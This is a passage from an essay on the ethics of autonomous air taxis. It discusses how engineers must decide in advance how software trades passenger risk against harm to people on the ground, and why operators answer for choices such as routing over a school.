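It would not free everyone from the tragic choice either. Engineers would have to decide in advance how much risk to passengers the software should accept to protect people on the ground, and they might find this distressing too. Danaher acknowledges that designing such machines can involve its own tragedy. The engineers would at least have time to consult other people and look for ways to avoid the choice altogether. An operator that sent its air taxis over a school with no open ground within gliding distance should answer for choosing that route, even if nobody deserved blame for what the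 software did after the engine failed.
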